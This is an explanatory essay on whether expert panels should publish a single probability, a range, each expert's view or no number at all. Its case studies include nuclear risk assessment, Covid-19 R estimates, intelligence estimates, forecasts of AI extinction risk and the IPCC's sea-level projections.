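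This rule addresses the common objection that experts who lack data should not invent numbers. Under EFSA's approach, experts who know little give a wide range, and those who know nothing give one that covers every possible value. The panel still has to judge how wide the range should be, and experts tend to make it too narrow.

### The range of defensible views

American earthquake specialists developed a procedure to deal with that tendency. In the 1980s two large studies estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and their average results differed widely. One of them, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, depended heavily on one expert whose model of ground motion gave much higher values than anyone else's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend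 a better method, and it reported in 1997.

The committee decided that a panel should try to represent the whole informed technical community, not simply collect its own members' opinions. It should try to capture the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that community would hold if it had studied the same evidence. The center is roughly the best estimate, the body is where most of the defensible answers lie, and the range includes the extreme answers that a competent specialist could still defend. The commission's 2012 guidance refers to technically defensible interpretations instead of the community's interpretations.

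The procedure separates two roles that ordinary panels mix up. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator weighs all the models, including any that nobody on the panel favours, without favouring her own. The evaluators arrange the remaining models in a logic tree, where each branch represents one possible answer to a disputed question and has a weight. They calculate the hazard along every path through the tree and report the whole distribution of results. A separate group of reviewers watches the process from the start and can object if the evaluators have left out a defensible view.

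If the panel on the poultry virus worked this way, the expert who answered 40% would not automatically get a fifth of the weight. She would argue for her estimate as a proponent, and the evaluators would decide how much support her model would have among specialists generally. They could give it 5% or 30%. The spread of opinion depends on who was invited, and this procedure avoids that weakness. The procedure also gives the evaluators a great deal of power, which is why the reviewers matter. The fuller versions take years, so they are better suited to assessing a reactor that will stand for decades than an epidemic whose cases double every fortnight.

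### When the range is too narrow

The best-known failure is the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team's charts did give ranges, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities of nuclear accidents.

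In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the commission that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group blamed sparse data, poor statistics, and a failure to carry the uncertainties consistently through the calculation. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

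One of the study's methods shows how a precise calculation can rest on very little. Suppose that each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts. If whatever stops one also stops the other, both fail once in 1,000. When in doubt between such extremes, the study used their geometric mean, which here is about once in 32,000. This is a compromise between two theories, and a range from one-fifth to five times that rate excludes the estimates from both.

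SPI-M-O's ranges had the same weakness, on a smaller scale. On 31 October 2020, when the British government announced a second lockdown for England, its slides, of which American Rhetoric has a copy, showed three estimates of new infections per day in England:

- the REACT-1 swab study: 86,300 to 105,800
- the Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey: 38,500 to 79,200
- SPI-M-O: 50,000 to 63,000

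REACT-1's entire range is above the other two. The data ended on different days, between 23 and 27 October, but the epidemic was growing too slowly for this to explain the gap of more than 20,000 infections a day between REACT-1 and SPI-M-O. At least one of the ranges was too narrow, as with the two surveys of deaths in the Iraq war.

Sometimes the modellers did not believe their own range. On 2 September, SPI-M-O estimated R in England at 0.9 to 1.0 but added that it did "not have confidence that R is currently below 1". Over the next four weeks, its range for the whole UK rose from 0.9–1.1 to 1.0–1.2 on 9 September, 1.2–1.5 on 23 September and finally 1.3–1.6. R was rising, so the early range may have been correct for the period it described, but that period was two or three weeks before publication because infected people take time to reach hospital. A reader who used the range as a guide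 to the present would have been wrong about the direction of the epidemic.

Nobody can say how often SPI-M-O's ranges contained the true R, because R cannot be observed directly. Manley and colleagues add that the groups did not all include the same kinds of uncertainty in their intervals. The "90%" is therefore less well supported than a weather forecaster's 70%, which can be checked against the weather that follows.

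Defenders of ranges can answer that a single figure would have been worse in every one of these cases. Lewis's group did not recommend giving up on numbers either, and it thought the study's methods were worth developing. A panel can also deliberately lower the confidence it attaches to a range. In its 2013 report, the IPCC calculated ranges that covered 90% of its climate models' projections of warming, but called them only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors that the models might share. Nobody can prove that 66% was the right figure, but it was closer than 90% to what the IPCC believed, and readers could see the adjustment.

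### When the range is too wide, or the reader picks an end

A panel that keeps adding doubts may end up with a range that rules out nothing useful. On 12 May 2021, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) put R in England between 0.8 and 1.1, so the epidemic "could be either flat, shrinking slowly, or growing slightly". The range fairly reflected the uncertainty, but the statement also contained more important news. A new variant, later named Delta, was spreading in places such as Bolton and Bedford, and one group estimated its R at about 1.64. The national average hid this growth because the older variant was still declining almost everywhere. Similarly, in December, EMRG's *Consensus Statement* (2021), from the review group that had taken over the estimates, warned that they would not yet fully reflect Omicron, which was doubling about every two days.

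Neither case is an argument for a single figure, which would also have hidden the variant. The remedy was to estimate a more useful quantity, which SPI-M-O did in May by reporting the new variant separately. A wide range is harder to narrow when the uncertainty comes from the epidemic itself. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* finds that the 90% intervals in the 2022 projections for England were widest around the peak of each wave, when hospital managers most want to know whether the worst is over.

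The other complaint is that readers will choose whichever end of the range suits them. In autumn 2020 four modelling groups prepared scenarios for the winter, and many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic, according to the chief medical officers' report. Those were separate scenarios rather than the ends of a range, but an upper limit is open to the same selective reporting.

In June 2020, SPI-M-O's charts carried a note that the midpoint of the range was not the group's view of the most likely value. On 1 July, a note with SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) put the most likely values "somewhere towards the middle". The last edition of UKHSA's *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the official web page for the estimates, described them only as "somewhere within the ranges". Someone who wanted to believe in the top or the bottom of the range could find support in that wording.

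An advisory body could publish a central estimate with the range and state the probability that the true value lies below or above it. "About 1.4, with a 5% chance that it is below 1.2 and a 5% chance that it is above 1.6" leaves readers much less room to choose the end they prefer. Experiments could test whether readers take in the extra words. Choosing an end also does no harm if the whole range is on one side of the decision threshold. At the end of September 2020, a minister could have preferred 1.3 or 1.6 and still concluded that the epidemic was growing, because both values are above 1.

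The range for the poultry virus, 1% to 10%, is harder to use because it includes the minister's threshold of 5%. Another difference is that R has a true value, which a range can contain or miss, whereas nobody will ever find out that the probability of a pandemic was really 7%. If the minister must decide today, she needs one probability. If she finds 1% and 10% equally believable, she should use their average, 5.5%, which is above her threshold, so she orders the vaccine.

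The range becomes useful if she can wait. Suppose a month of testing on farms would show whether the probability is closer to 1% or 10%. She may then prefer to pay for the tests before deciding, since a result near 1% would save her the cost of the vaccine. If the panel had told her only "5.5%", she would not have known that a month of testing could change the estimate so much. For the probability of a single event, then, a range can supplement one figure but cannot replace it.

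A range is least informative when the experts have split into camps. In September 2021 the models that Manley and colleagues fitted only to cases gave a combined R of 0.98 to 1.15 for England, and those fitted only to hospital data gave 0.8 to 0.93. A single range covering both would have been centred on about 0.97, which is outside both sets of estimates. The split may have arisen because schools had just gone back and hospital data are slow to show infections among children, who rarely need a hospital bed. A minister could have used that information, and two ranges, each labelled with the data behind it, would have helped her find it.

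## The case for publishing each expert's view

Two labelled ranges would show the minister that the modellers had split into camps. A panel could go further and give her each expert's estimate with the reasons for it. In *Keep it complex* (2010), an essay in *Nature*, Andy Stirling calls for scientific advice that is "plural and conditional", meaning that it sets out every reasonable interpretation of the evidence and explains what a reader would have to assume or value to accept each one.

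Stirling writes that committees often spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. His experience of setting standards for toxic substances convinced him that they would often do better to accept the disagreement and write down the reasons for it. He agrees that single risk figures can be useful for road accidents or familiar diseases, which have plenty of past cases, but he objects that committees treat unfamiliar dangers the same way.

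His main evidence comes from 63 studies of the damage that different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave a tiny uncertainty range or none at all. Yet results differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies, and the ranges overlapped so much that a government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who saw only one study, or only an average of all 63, would have wrongly thought the question settled, while a range covering all the results would have been too wide to be of much use to her.

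Stirling also points out that the early warnings about damage to the ozone layer, and about new ways for mad cow disease to spread, came from dissenters. A panel that reported only the agreed risks would have left out these warnings. This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody has counted the dissenters who warned of harms that never happened.

### When experts hold different models of the world

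David Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, warns against pooling the answers of experts who hold different models of the world. The poultry virus shows why. Suppose the experts who answered 2% and 40% disagree about pigs. If pigs can catch the virus, it could mix with human flu inside them and become better at spreading between people. Both experts accept that the probability of efficient spread is 41% if pigs can catch the virus and 1% if they cannot. Each expert's answer then depends only on *q*, the probability that pigs can catch it:

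answer = 41% × *q* + 1% × (1 − *q*)

The expert who answered 2% must think *q* is 2.5%, and the expert who answered 40% must think it is 97.5%. They disagree only about the pigs. If the panel publishes their average, 21%, the minister gets a probability that neither expert believes, and she does not learn that testing some pigs could settle the disagreement. If the panel publishes both answers with the reasons, she can order the tests right away.

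A panel can't always reduce a dispute to one testable question. Two climate modellers may differ in a hundred small assumptions, and neither may know which matters most. Even then, a minister can find out whether a policy works under both models or only under one.

### Leaving political choices to politicians

Moore and MacKenzie (2020), in *Policymaking During Crises*, are concerned with how leaders treat expert advice. Leaders can dismiss advice they dislike as politically motivated. They can also try to avoid blame for an unpopular decision by claiming that the experts made it, as British ministers did when they said they were "following the science" on Covid-19. If the experts have already published their disagreement about, say, how well face masks work, a minister will find it harder to claim that science alone required her decision.

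Publishing each expert's view may also make it easier for a decision-maker to change her mind. Suppose she decides against buying vaccine, and three months later a vet finds the virus in pigs. If the panel published only "2%", she and her advisers appear to have been wrong. If it also published the case for 40%, she can say that the evidence now favours a view the panel had already described.

Moore and MacKenzie also argue that experts give better advice when others challenge them, because open argument exposes hidden assumptions and makes overconfidence less likely. Officials made the same claim about SAGE's private discussions, so the argument supports disagreement within a panel more clearly than it supports publishing it.

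Stirling argues that a single figure is easier to manipulate than several published views, because anyone who wants to influence the advice has only one number to change. A minister could still pick the expert she likes, which a single figure is meant to prevent, but when the views are public, readers can at least see which ones she passed over.

Stirling also saw a divided committee work well when he sat on the British government's scientific review of genetically modified crops in 2003. The review described the gaps in knowledge and the members' differing views. Stirling says that supporters and critics of the crops cooperated better because neither side had to win. Medley, however, thought that the need to agree held SAGE's modellers together. Each man knew his own committee, but neither could compare how it worked with and without the need to agree.

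Officials may be more hostile than ministers to advice that sets out each expert's view. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues asked leading advisers to score the options for GM crops, and mapped how the rankings changed with each adviser's assumptions and priorities. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. When he finally presented them to the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, she was pleased to have the alternatives laid out.

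### Ways to publish separate views

The simplest format is a table of estimates. The panel on the poultry virus might publish this one.

| Expert | Probability | Main reason | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Similar viruses have infected farm workers for decades without spreading | Confirmed spread within a household |
| B | 1% | The virus needs several mutations at once | A patient's sample with two of them |
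| C | 2% | Pigs probably cannot catch it | Infected pigs |
| D | 10% | Doctors may have missed early chains of infection | Blood tests showing no infections in workers' families |
| E | 40% | Pigs probably can catch it | Repeated negative tests in pigs |

The last two columns are more useful than the numbers alone, because they show the minister which tests to pay for. The panel can replace the letters with names. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, reports how its individual members differ and why. Stirling asks why scientific committees do not normally do the same. One answer is that the Bank's committee makes the decision itself, so its members are accounting for their own votes, whereas SAGE only advises.

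A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by American intelligence agencies, and an agency that rejects one of its judgements can explain why in a note or a separate passage. In October 2002 the estimate on Iraq reported that most agencies thought Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

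The format let anyone who read the full classified document find the objections. But in a short public version released that month, the CIA said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not mention that the doubters included the department with the most expertise in uranium enrichment. A dissenting note is of little use to people who read only a summary that omits who dissented and why.

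The IPCC also allows minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, finds that IPCC authors and governments rarely use them. He reports an argument that the IPCC should help minorities write them, because credible dissent would show that the process was fair. Moore and MacKenzie also favour minority reports. They think publishing a committee's whole discussion would discourage members from speaking honestly, whereas a minority can word a short statement carefully.

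Experts can also vote. Moore and MacKenzie describe American committees that voted on whether a substance could reasonably be considered a cause of cancer. The votes showed that specialists from different disciplines judged the risks differently. They also suggest a tribunal, where rival experts question each other in front of other scientists or members of the public.

A panel can print each computer model's result on its own line, with the data and main assumptions beside it. This would have shown ministers the split between SPI-M-O's models in September 2021. It also helps if the modellers all answer the same question for the same date. Otherwise, readers may mistake a difference in the questions for a disagreement about the virus.

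*Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) proposes an eight-step process for consulting a whole field instead of a small panel.

1. Find the relevant research.
2. Mark the individual arguments in each paper.
3. Transfer them to a template that software can read.
4. Build an argument map, a diagram that links each claim to the evidence for and against it.
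5. Ask the leading scientists on each side to comment and correct it.
6. Invite many other researchers in the field to vote and comment.
7. Add up the votes in the style of a University of Chicago poll of economists, which publishes both the overall result and each economist's answer.
8. Publish the map with the result of the poll.

Hahn and her colleagues would ask the voters how confident they are in each theory and how strong they find each piece of evidence. They give three reasons for going beyond the leading experts. People who have fought over a question for years may struggle to describe it fairly. The two sides may also disagree about which data matter and what makes a theory good. Finally, the wider scientific community eventually settles such disputes. From the results, a minister could see that most of the field favours one theory and still look up the study the others rely on.

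So far they have tried only the first four steps. They mapped four papers from a long debate about whether people understand "40 out of 100" more easily than "40%". They warn that two analysts may find different arguments in the same paper, so each analysed the first paper alone before they met to agree on one version. They judged the method feasible but did not run the poll or try the map on policymakers. The full debate spans numerous articles in dozens of journals, and a panel would need many volunteers to map that much literature during an emergency.

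### The search for Osama bin Laden

In spring 2011 American intelligence officials suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama asked his advisers how sure they were. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, give the figures from a published account of a meeting that March:

- the CIA officer who led the search: 95%
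- most of the others: about 80%
- Michael Morell, a senior CIA official: 60%
- the most doubtful: 40% or even 30%

Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on about 50–50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think his advisers should have given him one combined probability.

Friedman and Zeckhauser ask the reader to imagine two urns of marbles. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. A president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable is in the same position, so he should act as if the probability were 60%. If he thinks the higher estimate is twice as credible, he should give it twice the weight, which makes the probability 67%. Any other figure would contradict his own view of the two estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude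 that a list of probabilities always implies a single one, whether or not anybody calculates it.

They give equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% and get 69%, well above Obama's 50%. They would have given the lowest estimate less weight, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. In an interview on the public radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by choosing 50–50 Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

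Friedman and Zeckhauser differ from Stirling mainly on who should decide how much weight each expert deserves. They want the analysts to decide, because the president is not trained to do it and may not know the people advising him. They admit that any method of weighting will be subjective and contentious, which Stirling sees as a reason to show the decision-maker the separate views. Obama at least knew that his advisers disagreed. If they had told him only "69%", he could not have questioned the weights behind that figure.

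Averaging can also go badly wrong if the experts have different information. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that it is secretly importing weapons and moves to 30%. The other learns that its air force is holding unannounced exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either of them. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives 84%:

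- starting odds: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- the weapons multiply the odds by 8.1, which takes them to 0.43, or 30%
- the exercises multiply them by 12.7, which takes them to 5.4, or 84%

Readers would need to see both analysts' reasons, not just the average, to notice this. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the analysts should share their information before anyone combines their estimates. In the Abbottabad case, the analysts had mostly done so. Morell said everyone was looking at the same intelligence and the differences came from past experience. His own experience included the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which had made him cautious.

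Friedman and Zeckhauser also want advisers to say how far the combined figure might move if more intelligence came in. For the poultry virus, a panel that gave equal weight to the two experts who disagree about pigs could write, "The probability is 21%, and tests on pigs would move it close to 1% or 41%." But the panel can write this only if it has asked each expert for her reasons, so even a good single figure requires some of Stirling's method.

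Obama ordered the raid despite his confusion, and bin Laden was there. That single outcome cannot show whether 50%, 69% or 95% was the best estimate.

### Time, abuse and false balance

Chris Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that in the early months ministers usually met within two or three hours of the start of a SAGE meeting (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023*, 2023). He said recording every opinion would have delayed the minutes, partly because experts tend to feel that minutes misrepresent them and ask for changes. A few people read the short minutes, but he thought nobody would have read 20 or 30 pages.

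Whitty also said that the minutes gave a "central view" rather than a consensus, and that some participants might still doubt that view. He and Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, described the range of opinion to ministers in person and corrected each other if necessary. The inquiry's lawyer pointed out that these briefings were mostly unrecorded and that only the people in the room heard them. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness and said that SAGE could have issued short minutes at once and a longer set later.

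A table of five estimates fits on one page, so the objection about time applies mainly to long minutes. Leaving disagreement out of the record also has drawbacks. On 10 March 2020 Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist on SAGE, emailed a paper directly to an adviser in Downing Street. He later said he would not have done so if he had been satisfied that ministers were hearing his views. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Vallance had relayed Ferguson's views accurately, but a written note of the disagreement would have let him check.

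The pressure on named experts is harder to deal with. GO-Science cites a press survey from late 2021 in which three quarters of the Covid-19 advisers who took part reported significant abuse, including death threats. Stirling himself says the minutes of the GM crops review recorded covert attempts to damage his career. Experts in politicised fields may respond by admitting less disagreement. The survey *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) found climate scientists less willing than astrophysicists to acknowledge it, although climate scientists may also have less to disagree about.

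A panel can publish the estimates and reasons without names, as in the table for the poultry virus, but this only partially protects the experts. SAGE's minutes did not attribute remarks to individuals, but the list of participants was public, and in a small field colleagues can often guess who holds which view. Readers also can't check an anonymous expert's interests or past forecasts. A panel could let each expert keep the same code letter from year to year, so that readers could follow her record without knowing who she is.

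The last objection is that printing every view side by side makes a fringe opinion look as respectable as a well-supported one. In October 2020 a group of scientists issued the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued for protecting vulnerable people while the virus spread among everyone else. Whitty told the inquiry that they were "just wrong". Their plan assumed that infection gave lasting immunity, which proved false, and that officials could identify and isolate everyone at high risk. He gave the example of Boris Johnson, then prime minister, who became seriously ill but would probably not have been on anyone's high-risk list. Whitty thought this was one of the few proposals that scientists should firmly reject rather than debate.

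An advisory body can publish disagreement without giving every view equal space. It can report how many experts hold each view, as Hahn's poll would do for a whole field. Moore and MacKenzie expect public debate and voting to filter out the less credible claims. A count is only a rough guide, though, because ten experts who rely on the same faulty model can outvote one who has noticed the fault. A better test for including an estimate is whether its author can answer the other experts' criticisms, which is how SPI-M-O dealt with unusual values of R. Critics of the IPCC have sometimes treated a single dissenter as enough to discredit its conclusions, a tactic that works best against a panel that bases its authority on unanimity.

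The panel still has to decide which views to leave out, and it may exclude someone who turns out to be right. It can reduce that danger by publishing its reasons for each exclusion. Whitty's reasons for rejecting the declaration were specific enough for other scientists to check.

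## The case for giving no number

A table of five estimates is only worth publishing if the experts had some basis for their numbers. Suppose the expert who answered 2% had no past outbreaks to count, no tested model and no record of forecasting anything similar. The secretariat asked her for a percentage, and 2% felt about right. Once the panel prints it, the minister may trust it as much as she trusts the figures for road deaths, and her officials may multiply it by the cost of a pandemic. Everyone would be acting sensibly, but the result would depend on a feeling. Averaging five such estimates or publishing their range does not give them a better basis. The panel could instead describe what it knows about the virus and decline to give a probability.

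### Risk and uncertainty

This argument rests on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. A gambler faces risk because he can calculate the odds of a fair die from its shape. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a house fire that way, but he also faces risk because he can count how many similar houses burned down in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces uncertainty because he can't calculate the odds and no earlier decisions are similar enough to count.

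Knight wrote that a businessman like the manufacturer forms the best estimate he can of his chances, and also judges how likely that estimate is to be right. His distinction is therefore a better argument for putting a warning on a number than for leaving it out. To justify leaving it out, a panel has to show that the number would mislead readers even with the warning.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

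In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to show this for existential risk from AI, the danger that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or her own judgement. These three methods are close to Knight's.

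Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one being forecast. Car insurers have good reference classes, and using different data might change their estimates by about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for someone forecasting whether a country will leave the euro, but she can look at failed negotiations or other withdrawals from treaties. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

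Deduction needs a theory that people have good reason to trust. Scientists have one for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids, and the comparison does not address loss of control.

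The remaining basis for a number is judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the written reasons, which contained no quantitative models and much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

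Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a panel can avoid the problem by trusting the forecasters with the best records. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A judge marks them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not).

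- Only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, so the cautious forecaster goes wrong only there.
- On those questions, her score is worse by about 0.00003 on average.
- Over all the questions, it is worse by about 0.0000003.
- Luck changes the score on a single question by a few tenths.

The judge would need about a trillion questions to be confident of identifying the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. This goes too far. The number is so large in great part because the forecasters get different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that someone good at forecasting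 elections, or even rare floods, may have no special skill at forecasting what AI will do.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They admit there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they leave those out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That is a political view, and it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

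The main argument for giving no number is political. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster thought the chance was 10%" is not one. Small differences between guesses also matter enormously when the stakes are this high. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government using these figures in a cost-benefit calculation might take drastic measures in the first case and modest ones in the second, with no evidence for choosing between the figures.

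Narayanan and Kapoor are content for forecasters to keep publishing if they explain their methods. They also accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the economy, because forecasters can build up a track record on those. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended that governments try to reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of acting on a probability of catastrophe.

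Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the quality of these estimates, and had said that they had no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. One quick reply to the essay, Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), still accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief that a person can have about any event, however unusual.

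In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander found a more serious weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Another commenter thought the probabilities were even less useful than the essay claimed, because it is unclear what precautions forecasters are assuming. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on keeping their systems under control as part of making a good product, so no one can say what the risk would be without precautions.

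### The ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report

In 2007 the IPCC had good models for some causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms and the melting of mountain glaciers. But scientists had recently seen ice at the edges of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets sliding faster into the sea, and no model could yet reproduce this properly.

In its table of projections for the 2090s, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) gave a best estimate and a likely range for temperature, but only a "model-based range" for sea level. That range went from 18–38 cm under the lowest emissions to 26–59 cm under the highest, and excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to the text, the upper ends would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in step with temperature. Larger values were possible, but scientists understood the ice too poorly to say how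 likely they were, or to give a best estimate or an upper limit for sea level rise.

The full IPCC (2007) report considered three possibilities for the recent acceleration of the ice. It could persist at the same rate, as the table assumed; die away, which would take 2 cm off the total; or grow with the temperature, which would add the 10 to 20 cm. The report stressed that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three.

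Many journalists reported the table as good news. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, described the coverage on the blog RealClimate (2007). Some articles said the IPCC had cut its upper limit from 88 cm in its 2001 report to 59 cm. But the 88 cm had included an allowance for changes in Greenland's ice flow, and the two figures covered different dates and used different confidence levels. Scientists had become less certain about the ice since 2001, so they now discussed it outside the range, which helped make the printed range narrower.

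Rahmstorf also objected to the table itself. It assumed that the recent ice loss would continue unchanged, so it mixed a guess about the ice with much more reliable estimates. The German delegation proposed removing the guess and discussing ice flow only in the text. No other delegation supported this, and the authors said they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The German table would have been clearer, but its upper limit would have been slightly below 59 cm, which might have reassured careless readers even more.

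Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that printing these as numbers had fixed them in the minds of policymakers, who also needed to understand the extremes. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Oppenheimer gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who was telling American audiences that sea-level rise was no big deal. Lomborg quoted the IPCC's printed range, but the warning about the models was elsewhere in the report.

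The climate scientist James Hansen, in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), also thought his colleagues were too cautious about describing the worst possibilities. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, defended the IPCC. It called several of Oppenheimer's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC's authors to understate the risk. The authors had, after all, stated in the summary that they could not give an upper limit.

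The IPCC made a mistake by giving a number for part of the danger and only words for the rest, because readers remembered the number. If a panel leaves something it can't estimate out of a range, it should expect readers to remember the range and forget the omission, however clearly it labels the table.

In 2021 the IPCC tried a different approach. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 cm to 1.01 m by 2100. Its summary added that the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m, and marked this statement "low confidence" because scientists still understood the ice poorly. A dashed line on the chart showed this high-end case above the shaded likely range. The IPCC based the high-end case partly on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements. Hulme thinks elicitation would have been useful in 2007 as well.

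An engineer can work out what a rise of 2 m would do to a sea wall, which she could not do with a warning that "larger values cannot be excluded". She still does not know how likely a 2 m rise is, and the label makes clear that the figure is not a forecast.

### "A serious possibility"

When a panel gives no numbers, its wording can hide a disagreement even from the people who wrote it. This happened in 1951, when an estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

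Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and they gave odds ranging from 1:4 to 4:1. They had worked on the text together and agreed on the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the danger. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

Kent proposed a short list of terms with numbers attached. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions, which Kent conceded. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such words and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on others.

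Analysts were still objecting to numbers in 2007. An American intelligence estimate on Iraq from that year, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, explained its terms in a note but gave no numbers, because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Yet according to the same note, the analysts used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event with serious consequences.

Kent accepted that analysts sometimes have no basis for giving odds. In those cases, they should call the event "possible", with no modifier, and add nothing more. "Serious possibility" was wrong because it implied odds without stating them. His rule works only if analysts keep the word for important events, since readers stop noticing it when a report calls everything possible. A panel that wants to give no number for the poultry virus should also drop the word "unlikely", because it implies odds too,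 unless the members have roughly agreed what it means.

### Does silence only hide the estimate?

The main objection to giving no number is that someone has to estimate the probability anyway. If a minister would order vaccine at any probability above 5% but doesn't order it, she is acting as if the probability were 5% or lower.

An official can also use bets to get a number from an expert who says she has none. He offers her a choice between winning £100 if the virus spreads efficiently between people and winning £100 if she draws a red marble from an urn. If she prefers the marble bet when 10% of the marbles are red, but the virus bet when only 1% are, her probability is between 1% and 10%. He can change the proportion of red marbles until she has no preference, and that proportion is her probability. As the essay in Issues in Science and Technology notes, the formal definition of a subjective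 probability is based on gambles like these.

This method always produces a number, even from someone who knows nothing about viruses. The number shows that the expert has a degree of belief, but not that the minister should prefer it to her own. If the panel knows no more than she does, she loses nothing when it gives no number, and she has to defend the guess as hers. If the panel does know more, she will make a worse guess without its help. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 2% may still be sure that the risk is below 20%, and the minister should hear that.

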